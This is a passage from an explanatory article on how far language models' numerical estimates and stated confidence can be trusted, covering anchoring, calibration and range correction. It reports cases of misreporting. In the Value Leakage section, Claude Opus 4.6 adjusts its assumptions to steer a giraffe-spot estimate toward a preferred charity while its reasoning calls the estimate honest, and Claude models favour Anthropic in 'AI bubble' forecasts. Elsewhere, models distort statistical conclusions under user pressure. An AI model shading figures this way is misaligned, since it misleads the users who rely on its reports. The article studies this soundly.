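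The combined columns are more encouraging. In nearly every comparison, adding the model's distribution to the data brought the estimate closer to the truth more often than not, even for jobs, where the model alone did badly. The exception was health with 30 patients, where it made no difference. These percentages count how often the combined estimate was closer, not by how much. The combination weights each source by its precision. Suppose a model estimates a group's average weight at 80 kg, give or take 5 kg, and five patients average 90 kg with a standard error of 9 kg. The combined estimate is about 82 kg, much closer to the model's figure because the model's stated uncertainty is smaller. The gain from adding the model must shrink as the data come to outweigh it.

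The models tended to overestimate. For every model family, the true value fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted distribution more than 25% of the time. In company finance, it also fell in the highest quarter too often, so much of the excess in the lowest quarter there may come from distributions that were too narrow. Even for the best models, a range had to extend three standard deviations on either side of the mean to include 80% of the true values for companies, compared with 1.3 for a bell curve.

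A wider distribution was a useful sign of a larger error for health statistics, but not a reliable one for jobs or companies. So a user who has learned to trust a model's narrow ranges in one field can't assume they are as informative in another.

All these results come from old models. The test included GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the newest of which were released in spring 2025. Estimates from later models may well be worth more than five observations, and their bias may differ in size or direction.

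### Is there a general direction?

Hobor and colleagues, who tested newer models, found the opposite on health, with models greatly underestimating how common conditions are. The two results need not conflict, because many of the health questions in OPENESTIMATE ask for an average, such as weight or cholesterol, while Hobor and colleagues asked for the percentage of a subgroup with some condition. A model that is unsure may fall back on a familiar figure, which could be above or below the truth. Most diseases are rare in the general population, so a familiar rate will be too low for an older or sicker subgroup. The companies that appear most in news and business writing have raised unusually large sums, so a familiar funding figure will probably be too high. Neither study tested this explanation.

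In experiments on stock orders, models can order too little or too much depending on the profit margin. In the "newsvendor" problem, a shop orders once, before it knows demand. It should order more than average demand if the margin is high and less if it is low. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave three models this problem and found that they ordered too close to average demand, as people do. They ordered 56 units too few on average in one high-margin case and 45 too many in one low-margin case. When demand was skewed, the models still ordered too much at low margins but no longer consistently ordered too little at high ones.

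Models also sometimes avoid middle values. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely one everyday event was to follow from another. The models rarely gave values near the middle, even for items where people did. Because models' estimates are too high in some tasks and too low in others, no general correction such as "add 10%" is safe. The only way to find the bias for a particular kind of figure is to compare past estimates with what happened.

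### Irrelevant numbers

A model's central figure can also shift because of something in the prompt. The best-studied case is anchoring, in which a number the estimator has just seen pulls the estimate towards it. Researchers measure it by putting a high number in some prompts and a low one in others, then dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the numbers. This ratio, the anchoring index, is 0 if the numbers had no effect and 1 if the estimates moved as far as the numbers did. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, calculates the index using the logarithms of the numbers and estimates. If a prompt containing £150,000 leads to an estimate of £110,000, and one containing £67,000 leads to £90,000, the index is about 0.25.

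Jhang used 50 factual questions and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true answer and at the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang told the models that the anchors came from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchors barely affected GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the small open model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, meaning its answers shifted almost as much as the anchors did.

The newer models' resistance is less reassuring than it looks, because preliminary tests suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that knowledge made a great difference for the open model gpt-oss-120B. Its median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented commodities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, compared with about 0.49 for people in earlier research. Bose points out that the high index may not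 reflect a bias, since using the number in the prompt may be rational when it is the only information about an invented quantity.

Most figures that people ask for lie between these extremes. For example, a model may have some information about repair costs, but not the cost of a particular repair. Bose did not test questions of this kind. According to a summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that a model's susceptibility to anchors depends on its confidence as well as its accuracy. Models with low confidence were susceptible even when their answers were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist anchors.

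The size of the effect also depends on how the test is set up. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test on nine models, varying the question, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor and how the prompt introduced it. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, compared with a usual human range of 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could pick versions that show models anchoring like people or not anchoring at all, so an index from one set of prompts deserves little weight.

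A model that sees an earlier figure for the same thing can anchor on it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded answers with or without a low score from an earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when they saw the earlier one, by 0.09 to 0.71 standard deviations. Numbers inside images can have the same effect. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) added numbers from 0 to 10 to images that six models had to score. The added numbers explained 18% to 77% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model.

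An owner who wants to check a builder's quote of £150,000 should therefore get the model's estimate before mentioning the quote. A real quote is evidence, unlike a random number, and a good estimate should account for it. But if the model has already seen the quote, the owner cannot tell how independent the estimate is.

### Figures the user hopes for

A model's tendency to agree with its user, called sycophancy, can be hard to distinguish from anchoring when the answer is a number. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift towards an answer in the prompt whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief. A client who writes "I think it's about £60,000" may pull the estimate down just by mentioning the number.

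*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bet would shift models' estimates. The prompts asked for the most accurate single number for quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other prompts swapped the causes but kept the threshold, so any effect of the threshold number itself cancelled out. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that sent money to the good cause half the time.

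Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. In one example, Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million giraffe spots, then lowered its assumed number of spots per giraffe several times until the total was 36 million, below the 40 million threshold. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

Betley and colleagues attribute this to the models' own values and distinguish it from sycophancy. But when the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. The bet is artificial, and the effect was often much smaller when the prompt included the standard instructions from Anthropic's Claude app. In a more realistic test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within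 five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference.

Pressure from the user can also change what a model concludes from the same figures. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results, with 30 runs for each combination of data and instructions. When the data showed a real effect and the instructions were neutral, the model never misreported it. When the prompt demanded brutal criticism and no benefit of the doubt, 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on the effect. When the prompt asked the model to find anything positive in a study that was too small to be conclusive, all 30 reports reached the wrong conclusion, mostly by presenting the study as good evidence of no effect. Another language model marked the reports,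 so the exact counts are uncertain, but the contrast with the neutral prompt is very large.

The numbers themselves may be harder to move. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two AI agents analysed data from published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable when the prompt asked outright for significant results. When the prompt instead presented the search for such results as a way to bound the uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and produced inflated estimates. A request for "the upper end of the plausible range" could lead to the same kind of search, and the resulting figure shouldn't replace the central estimate.

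### Round numbers, wording and the person described

Models often round their figures. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, found that between 89% and 97% of the percentages GPT-5.4 models recommended were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected if every whole percentage were equally likely. Web search lowered the share to between 63% and 69% for these models, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o.

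Rounding to the nearest 5 moves a figure by at most 2.5 points. That hardly matters for a 40% share of a portfolio, but rounding the share of people with a disease from 3% to 5% makes it two-thirds too high. Whether models round also depends on the task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions avoided round numbers when asked to pick any number they liked, while versions without that training did not. Round figures in estimates may therefore reflect how people usually write estimates.

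Changes in wording have mixed effects. Renda and colleagues varied the system prompt and the way they asked for the distribution, and neither made much difference to GPT-4o or o4-mini. Jhang asked models for the overall success rate across two groups, giving them each group's success rate in one version of the problem and its failure rate in the other, so the correct answer was the same. Asking for five weighted candidate answers instead of five unweighted ones widened the gap between the two versions by 3.9 percentage points.

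Most evidence on how the person described in a prompt affects a model's answers comes from decisions rather than estimates. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Betley and colleagues, models assessing job applications favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning it in their reasoning. A salary estimate or a valuation of a claim could shift in the same way, and a user can check by changing the name and asking again.

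### Why a biased centre makes a range worse

Suppose repair bills scatter around a model's estimates in a bell curve with a standard deviation of £12,000. A range of £20,000 on either side of the estimate then contains about 90% of the bills. If the estimates are £12,000 too low on average, the same range contains only 74%. About one bill in four then exceeds the upper end, instead of one in twenty, and almost none fall below the lower end.

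A more precise model with the same bias does even worse. If the standard deviation is only £6,000, a range of £10,000 on either side of the estimate would contain 90% of bills if there were no bias, but it contains 37% when the estimates are £12,000 too low. The narrower range looks better, and a user who sees only the two ranges can't tell that it is less likely to contain the bill.

Averaging repeated answers removes the scatter but leaves the bias. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an average of n independent answers is

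√(bias² + scatter² ÷ n)

Suppose the true bill is £100,000 and a model's answers scatter around £88,000 with a standard deviation of £12,000. A single answer has a typical error of about £17,000. The average of 100 answers has a typical error of about £12,100, and more runs cannot reduce it below £12,000. Someone who applies the textbook formula for sampling error to the 100 answers will get a 90% range of about £86,000 to £90,000, the top of which is still £10,000 below the true bill.

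Repeated answers from one model may also have little scatter to remove. Kamath and colleagues asked every model each question 30 times, and the answers almost always varied less than those of 25 to 30 different people. Asking one model 30 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 30 people.

Asking for several estimates within one answer is no more dependable. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. In another test, gpt-oss-120B was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. The right answer is close to 100%, but the average was about 10 points further from it with five estimates than with one.

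Averaging across models can help if some overestimate and others underestimate, but it cannot remove a bias they share. In OPENESTIMATE, every model family tended to overestimate, so an average of their figures would probably also be too high. Real observations do not share the models' bias, so even five observations can improve an estimate that another hundred model runs would not change.

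## Does a model's stated confidence show which figures to trust?

Checking a model's estimates against real observations takes time, so someone with 50 repair estimates will want to know which to check first. They could ask the model how confident it is in each one. Its percentages are often a modest guide to which of two similar answers is more likely to be right, but a poor guide to how likely either one is to be right.

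### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model estimates the cost of ten repairs and gives each estimate a 70% chance of being within 10% of the bill. If seven of them are that close, the model is perfectly calibrated on these repairs. But its stated confidence doesn't help identify the three bad estimates, because it is the same for all ten.

Suppose a second model also got seven estimates right, with 98% confidence in each, and three wrong, with 90% confidence in each. Its average confidence was about 96%, far above its 70% accuracy, so it was badly calibrated. But anyone who noticed the pattern could have picked out all three wrong estimates. The second model had perfect discrimination, which means it gave every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one.

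Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random ordering, and the second has an AUROC of 1. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so changing the second model's 98% and 90% to 80% and 20% would leave its AUROC at 1.

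The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. In this example the first model scores slightly better (0.21 against 0.24, where lower is better), although its confidence cannot be used to tell which estimates are bad.

### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, meaning they committed to a plan of analysis in advance. The models' average confidence in their answers was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right.

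This nine-point gap combines errors in both directions, because the models tended to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists had already found this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. GPT-4o was right on 36% of logic puzzles from a law school admission test, with an average confidence of 86%. It was right on 93% of reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, but its average confidence was lower, at 79%. Difficulty also depends on the model. The reasoning model o3 solved 97% of the same logic puzzles and was underconfident, at 82%.

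Michael and colleagues explain the effect by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. In their account, confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The average gap of nine points therefore depends partly on the choice of tests, and harder tests would have produced a larger one.

A model's calibration also depends on the form of the question. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found that GPT-4o answered 35% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.45. When the prompt offered four possible answers, accuracy rose to 73% and the calibration error fell to 0.04. A person asking for a repair estimate can't give the model a list that includes the correct figure, so good calibration on multiple-choice tests may not carry over to cost estimates.

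### Guessing how long people live

One of the six question sets, LifeEval by Michael and colleagues, comes closer to a cost estimate. A model is given a person's sex and current age, and estimates the age at which they will die. It also gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, it might estimate that a 25-year-old American man will die at 78, with a 35% chance that this is within five years of the truth.

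Official US life tables show what share of such men die between 73 and 83, so the researchers could compare the stated probability with the actual one without waiting for outcomes. They could also make a question easier or harder by changing only the tolerance.

When the tolerance was one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the tolerance, but only about half as much as the actual probability did.

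The models' guesses were nearly as good as possible. The best guess for every question would have succeeded an average of 56.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the five reasoning models and 52.8% for the six others. Their confidence differed much more, averaging 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the others. Stated confidence followed the actual probability far more closely in the reasoning models, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48.

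Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme case. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each one-point increase in question difficulty, as happens when a model gives roughly the same confidence whatever the tolerance.

Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check for this and found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they found almost none in answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose calibration error was only 0.04, so memorised tables don't explain all of the reasoning models' success.

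Every LifeEval answer can be read as a range. For example, a guess of 78 with a 35% chance of being within five years is a 35% range from 73 to 83. The 20-year ranges contained the truth more often than the models stated, whereas the 90% ranges in earlier sections contained it less often. This may be because models in LifeEval are given the range's width and state a probability, the reverse of the other tests, or because lifespans are unusually well documented. Michael and colleagues did not also ask for ranges at a fixed probability, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

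The owner of the damaged building could still check a 90% range by asking the model, in a new conversation, for the probability that the bill will fall inside it. If the answer is 60%, the owner has reason to trust the range less.

### Accuracy and calibration in newer models

In the more recent *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times and asked for a probability with each answer. One researcher wrote the questions by hand and kept them private so that models could not train on them. They include spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

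Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% right, but the authors rank Claude Opus 4.6, with 76.0% right, as the best calibrated. They rank by Brier score, which rounds to 0.103 for both models, so the ranking is weak evidence of a difference. The gap is clearer on a smoothed measure of calibration error, where Opus scored 0.059 and Gemini 0.115. GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting had the lowest expected calibration error of the models, by a very small margin. The most accurate model was therefore not the best calibrated on any of these measures, though the best-calibrated model depends on the measure used.

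Five models had worse (higher) Brier scores than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This baseline is misleading because even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than it. For example, a model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% scores 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, was right 67% of the time and scored 0.191, so its stated confidence was more useful than a constant 67% would have been.

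Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse on this fairer comparison. It was right 55% of the time, so stating 55% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.25, better than its actual score of 0.367. A user would have done better to ignore its stated confidence and rely on its average accuracy. For Opus 4.6, stating its average accuracy for every answer would have scored 0.18, far worse than its actual 0.103.

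When the best models had no way to work out the answer to a four-option question, they usually gave a confidence of about 25%, the chance of guessing correctly. An open-ended request for a cost estimate has no equivalent baseline, because the chance that a blind guess is close enough depends on how much error is acceptable.

### Written confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers

Earlier studies disagreed about whether written confidence or token probabilities work better, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason. They took answers from five small open models, kept each answer and its written confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts.

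Written confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.57 when computed with the answer placed after the question alone, but 0.76 when it was placed after the prompt that originally produced it. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same answers about which method better separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, also found that token probabilities, read at the point where the model chose its answer, separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than written confidence did. For four models that answered without written reasoning, AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities and between 0.51 and 0.68 for written confidence. This advantage is of little use for models that reason first, because their token probabilities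 are misleadingly high.

For reasoning models, written confidence and agreement are the practical choices. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared them on three mid-sized open models and also averaged the two. The table shows the AUROC for each method:

| Questions | Written, 1 run | Written, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
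| Science, health and economics | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Two runs with both methods beat eight runs with either one. Written confidence from a single run had its lowest AUROC in law, at 0.57, barely better than chance. To use agreement for cost estimates, a user would have to choose a tolerance, for example by measuring the share of runs within 10% of the median. The paper did not test this.

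Written confidence is also coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify a large set of short texts and state its confidence. It used only eight different values, and it stated 95% more than half the time.

This makes it hard to choose a cut-off. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but getting above 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because no cut-off existed in between. When the researchers averaged over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities, they got hundreds of distinct values and needed to discard only 28.1% to get above 98%. The token probabilities therefore contained some information that the repeated "95%" left out, although the average AUROC across four datasets rose only from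 0.66 to 0.67.

### Does hesitant wording mean doubt?

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" in their working, and a user may take these as signs that the answer is doubtful. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this wording matches the model's internal uncertainty. Another language model rated how decisive each step of the working sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these ratings with three internal measures, one based on token probabilities, one on the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text), and one on how often a step stayed the same when the model wrote it again.

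Training a model to reason made its wording less certain but did not lower its confidence by these measures. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its token-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Prompts asking models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference on average.

The three internal measures also gave inconsistent results. Across whole answers, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-based measure but only 0.10 with the measure based on rewriting. "Internal uncertainty" may not be a single quantity that a model could report. Working that sounds hesitant is not enough reason to discard an estimate.

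### What "80% sure" means for a cost

Apart from LifeEval, these tests mostly use questions with one right answer. A cost estimate is almost never exactly right, so "£100,000, 80% sure" has no meaning until somebody says how close the estimate has to be. If it has to be within £10,000, the statement is equivalent to an 80% interval from £90,000 to £110,000.

The choice of tolerance can change the percentage completely. Suppose a model's uncertainty about the bill follows a bell curve centred on £100,000, with a standard deviation of £12,000. These statements then all describe the same forecast:

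| Distance from £100,000 | Probability that the bill is this close |
|---|---|
| £1,000 | 7% |
| £5,000 | 32% |
| £10,000 | 60% |
| £20,000 | 90% |

A useful statement of confidence in a cost estimate gives both a probability and a range. If a model says only that it is "90% sure", that figure could be well calibrated for being within £20,000 of the true cost but wildly overconfident for being within £5,000. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that researchers have usually studied the probability of an outcome and the range of possible amounts separately.

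Hedging words leave out even more. "Roughly £100,000" implies a range but doesn't give its width or the probability that it contains the true value. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) describes software that converts such words into ranges. The software's suggested range for "around" is five times as wide as the one for "about", a difference few readers would guess. It converts "of the order of £100,000" to a range of £50,000 to £500,000.

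The wording of an estimate can also suggest which values are more likely. Hénot-Mortier, Verheyen and colleagues found that "around" a number leads people to expect values near the middle more strongly than "between" two numbers does.

"Likely" describes a probability, so it has to refer to an event. If a model writes that the bill will "likely" be under £120,000, the reader still has to guess how probable that is, unless the prompt defines the word. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a scale on which "likely" meant 60% to 70% and "almost certain" meant 90% to 100%. On that scale, the bill has a 30% to 40% chance of being above £120,000, which is more than many owners would expect.

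Asking for a number is simpler, and Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* that people also understand numbers better. But a number can still be approximate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people often use multiples of 5, such as 65%, as round figures. In LifeEval, 91% of confidence values from models without reasoning training were multiples of 5, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

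### Imitation or information?

These results may mean that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Their company builds the kind of quantitative model they recommend instead, but independent research gives the argument some support.

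Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training data of open models for the source of their stated confidence. For each question, they found ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence. They estimated how strongly each text influenced the confidence the model gave.

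Texts about the subject had more influence than generic language about confidence in about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, but in about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. These estimates of influence are noisy, and Xia and colleagues warn against using them to judge individual answers.

A model that learned the phrase "90% sure" by imitating people can still use it more often when it is right. The AUROC values well above 0.5 and the close match between confidence and probability in LifeEval's reasoning models are hard to explain if the percentages are only imitation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also found that a model's internal activity just after an answer helped explain its stated confidence, even after accounting for token probabilities.

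In small models, stated confidence leaves out some of the model's internal information about whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Simple classifiers using the same models' internal states could still distinguish right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

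Kumaran suggests that stated confidence may partly reflect a model's willingness to give an answer, as well as the answer's accuracy. In the experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence, then later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, the rest still predicted the choice but barely predicted accuracy. High confidence may therefore show mainly that a model will stand by its figure, in which case asking "are you sure?" will add little.

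If a model's stated confidence is related to its accuracy, a user can adjust it using past results. Suppose a model gave each of 20 earlier repair estimates a 90% chance of being within 10% of the bill, and 12 of them were. The user can then treat the next "90%" as about 60%, although with only 20 cases the real rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can also bring stated confidence closer to how often the estimates are right, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports.

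The past results have to come from the same model, the same kind of question and the same tolerance. Subtracting the average overconfidence of nine points from every stated confidence in LifeEval would make the one-year figures more accurate but the 20-year figures less accurate. No single conversion from stated confidence to actual accuracy can work for GPT-4o on both the logic puzzles and the reading questions, because its average confidence was higher on the test where it was usually wrong.

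Rescaling also cannot separate answers that have the same stated confidence. If a model gives 95% confidence for 30 of its 50 repair estimates, and past results show that such estimates are right only 70% of the time, the owner can expect about nine of the 30 to be wrong but won't know which ones.

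## Why are the ranges too narrow, and how far can they be corrected?

Widening a model's ranges by an amount estimated from past errors works well on average. It is less clear why the ranges are too narrow to begin with. Researchers have proposed several causes, which could all operate together. They have tested these mostly on models' confidence in right-or-wrong answers, so the evidence about ranges is often indirect.

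### Imitation of human writing

Language models learn from what people write, and people tend to be overconfident. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, give this as a reason to expect overconfident models, but their results suggest that it doesn't fully explain the models' overconfidence. They gave models reasoning problems with known answers and asked how confident the models were, using methods from experiments on people. People were about as accurate as the more advanced models and far less overconfident. Imitation could still explain the difference if people sound more certain in published writing than in experiments. This is plausible because people tend to publish figures they are willing to defend.

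A second piece of evidence comes from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured these models' confidence by how often their repeated answers agreed in meaning. Base models of very different sizes were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Human overconfidence in the training text had therefore not carried over directly into the spread of their answers.

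Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation, which they partly prove. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training tends to remove the gap. This only works if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. It often can't when it has to work the answer out first, and base models did lose their calibration when they reasoned step by step. But long reasoning cannot be the only cause of narrow ranges, because Hobor and colleagues found comparable overconfidence in two models that answered without it.

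The spread of a model's repeated answers is also different from the range it writes. A base model could have a well-calibrated spread and still write "£90,000 to £110,000" because people often write ranges like that. Imitation is therefore still a reasonable explanation for why written ranges are too narrow, but these experiments did not test it.

### Training on examples and preferences

One stage in turning a base model into an assistant is preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces overconfidence to this stage, and specifically to people's bias against answers that express uncertainty. The paper studied wording, not numerical ranges, but if people also prefer "£90,000 to £110,000" to "£60,000 to £160,000", models will learn to give narrow ranges.

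Preferences can't be the only cause either. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared open models with and without instruction tuning on a multiple-choice exam. The tuned versions were overconfident whichever set of examples their developers had used.

The format of a conversation seems to add to the problem. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a probability for each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the user put forward the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the conversation presented them as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. An owner who wants a model to check a range may therefore get a slightly better answer by presenting it as somebody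 else's, though the model will probably still be too confident.

### Rewards for right answers

Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they try many answers and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for stating 99% confidence in a wrong answer and no reward for declining to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Kalai and colleagues showing that most tests of language models have the same flaw, so a model does best on them by always guessing.

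That explains why training fails to correct overconfidence, but the score can also create it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. A model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right will be correct 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives the first answer will be correct 60% of the time. The second model gets more reward, but its repeated answers no longer show any doubt. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency for training to concentrate probability on a single answer.

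*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three ways of training the small model Qwen3-4B on the same data. Imitating correct answers reduced the model's average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and a form of preference training made its confidence less reliable. The benefit of imitation seems to contradict the finding that instruction tuning causes overconfidence. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same seven kinds of task, whereas ordinary instruction tuning uses examples unlike the test questions.

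Other results are less clear. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B received further training that rewarded correct answers. This reduced its calibration error from 34 to 32 percentage points in mathematics but raised it from 47 to 52 points on other subjects. Qwen3 models had already been through reinforcement learning, so this experiment can't show how that earlier training affected calibration.

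For numerical estimates, developers may use a reward that falls with the square of the error. The best answer is then the average of the plausible values, and any variation around it lowers the expected reward. If the bill is equally likely to be £80,000 or £120,000, a model gets the highest expected reward by answering £100,000 every time. Its repeated answers then suggest that there is no uncertainty. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* and propose a different reward, described below.

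### The hypothesis that models use only part of their distribution

None of these causes directly explains why small models' ranges contain the truth about equally often whether the prompt specifies 90% or 99%. Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain this. They suppose that a model's information supports a full probability distribution for the answer, but that in each query the model uses only a slice of it as if it were the whole. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, called β, but its position varies randomly between queries.

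If β is 0.65, the model uses only 65% of its distribution in each query about the repair bill. It might use the part between the 10th and 75th percentiles in one query and the part between the 30th and 95th in the next. When asked for a 90% range, it cuts off 5% of that part at each end, so the range holds 90% of 65%, or about 59%, of the full distribution. A 99% range holds about 64%. Coverage can't rise above 65%, however high the requested level.

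Ranges that are simply too narrow would behave differently. If a model's uncertainty followed a bell curve with half the correct spread, asking for 99% would still help a great deal:

| Requested level | Slice of 65% | Bell curve with half the correct spread | GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 80% | 64% |

The slice explanation fits GPT-4o-mini's results much better, but so does the simpler explanation that the model writes about the same range whatever confidence level the prompt specifies. Results at lower levels favour the simpler explanation. If the full distribution is well calibrated, a slice can never give coverage above the requested level. But when Bahaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 60% ranges on general knowledge, 69% of them contained the answer.

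Epstein and colleagues present the hypothesis as an assumption and do not test it directly. One test would be to ask a model the same question many times. If the hypothesis holds with a β of 0.65, the lower end of a 90% range should move between roughly the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the full distribution, and the upper end should move with it, between roughly the 62nd and 97th. If the range hardly moves, the hypothesis is wrong, at least for that model.

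### Widening ranges by past errors

Conformal prediction can correct the ranges without identifying why they are too narrow. It widens them by an amount based on past errors. The "split" version calculates that amount from cases separate from those the user wants to predict. For example, the owner of many buildings could use a model's 90% ranges for 19 past repairs, along with the final bills, to correct the model's ranges for future repairs.

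The first step is to give each repair an error score, which is the distance by which the bill fell outside the range. If the bill was inside, the score is negative and shows how far it was from the nearer end. In thousands of pounds, four of the 19 might look like this:

| Model's range | Final bill | Error score |
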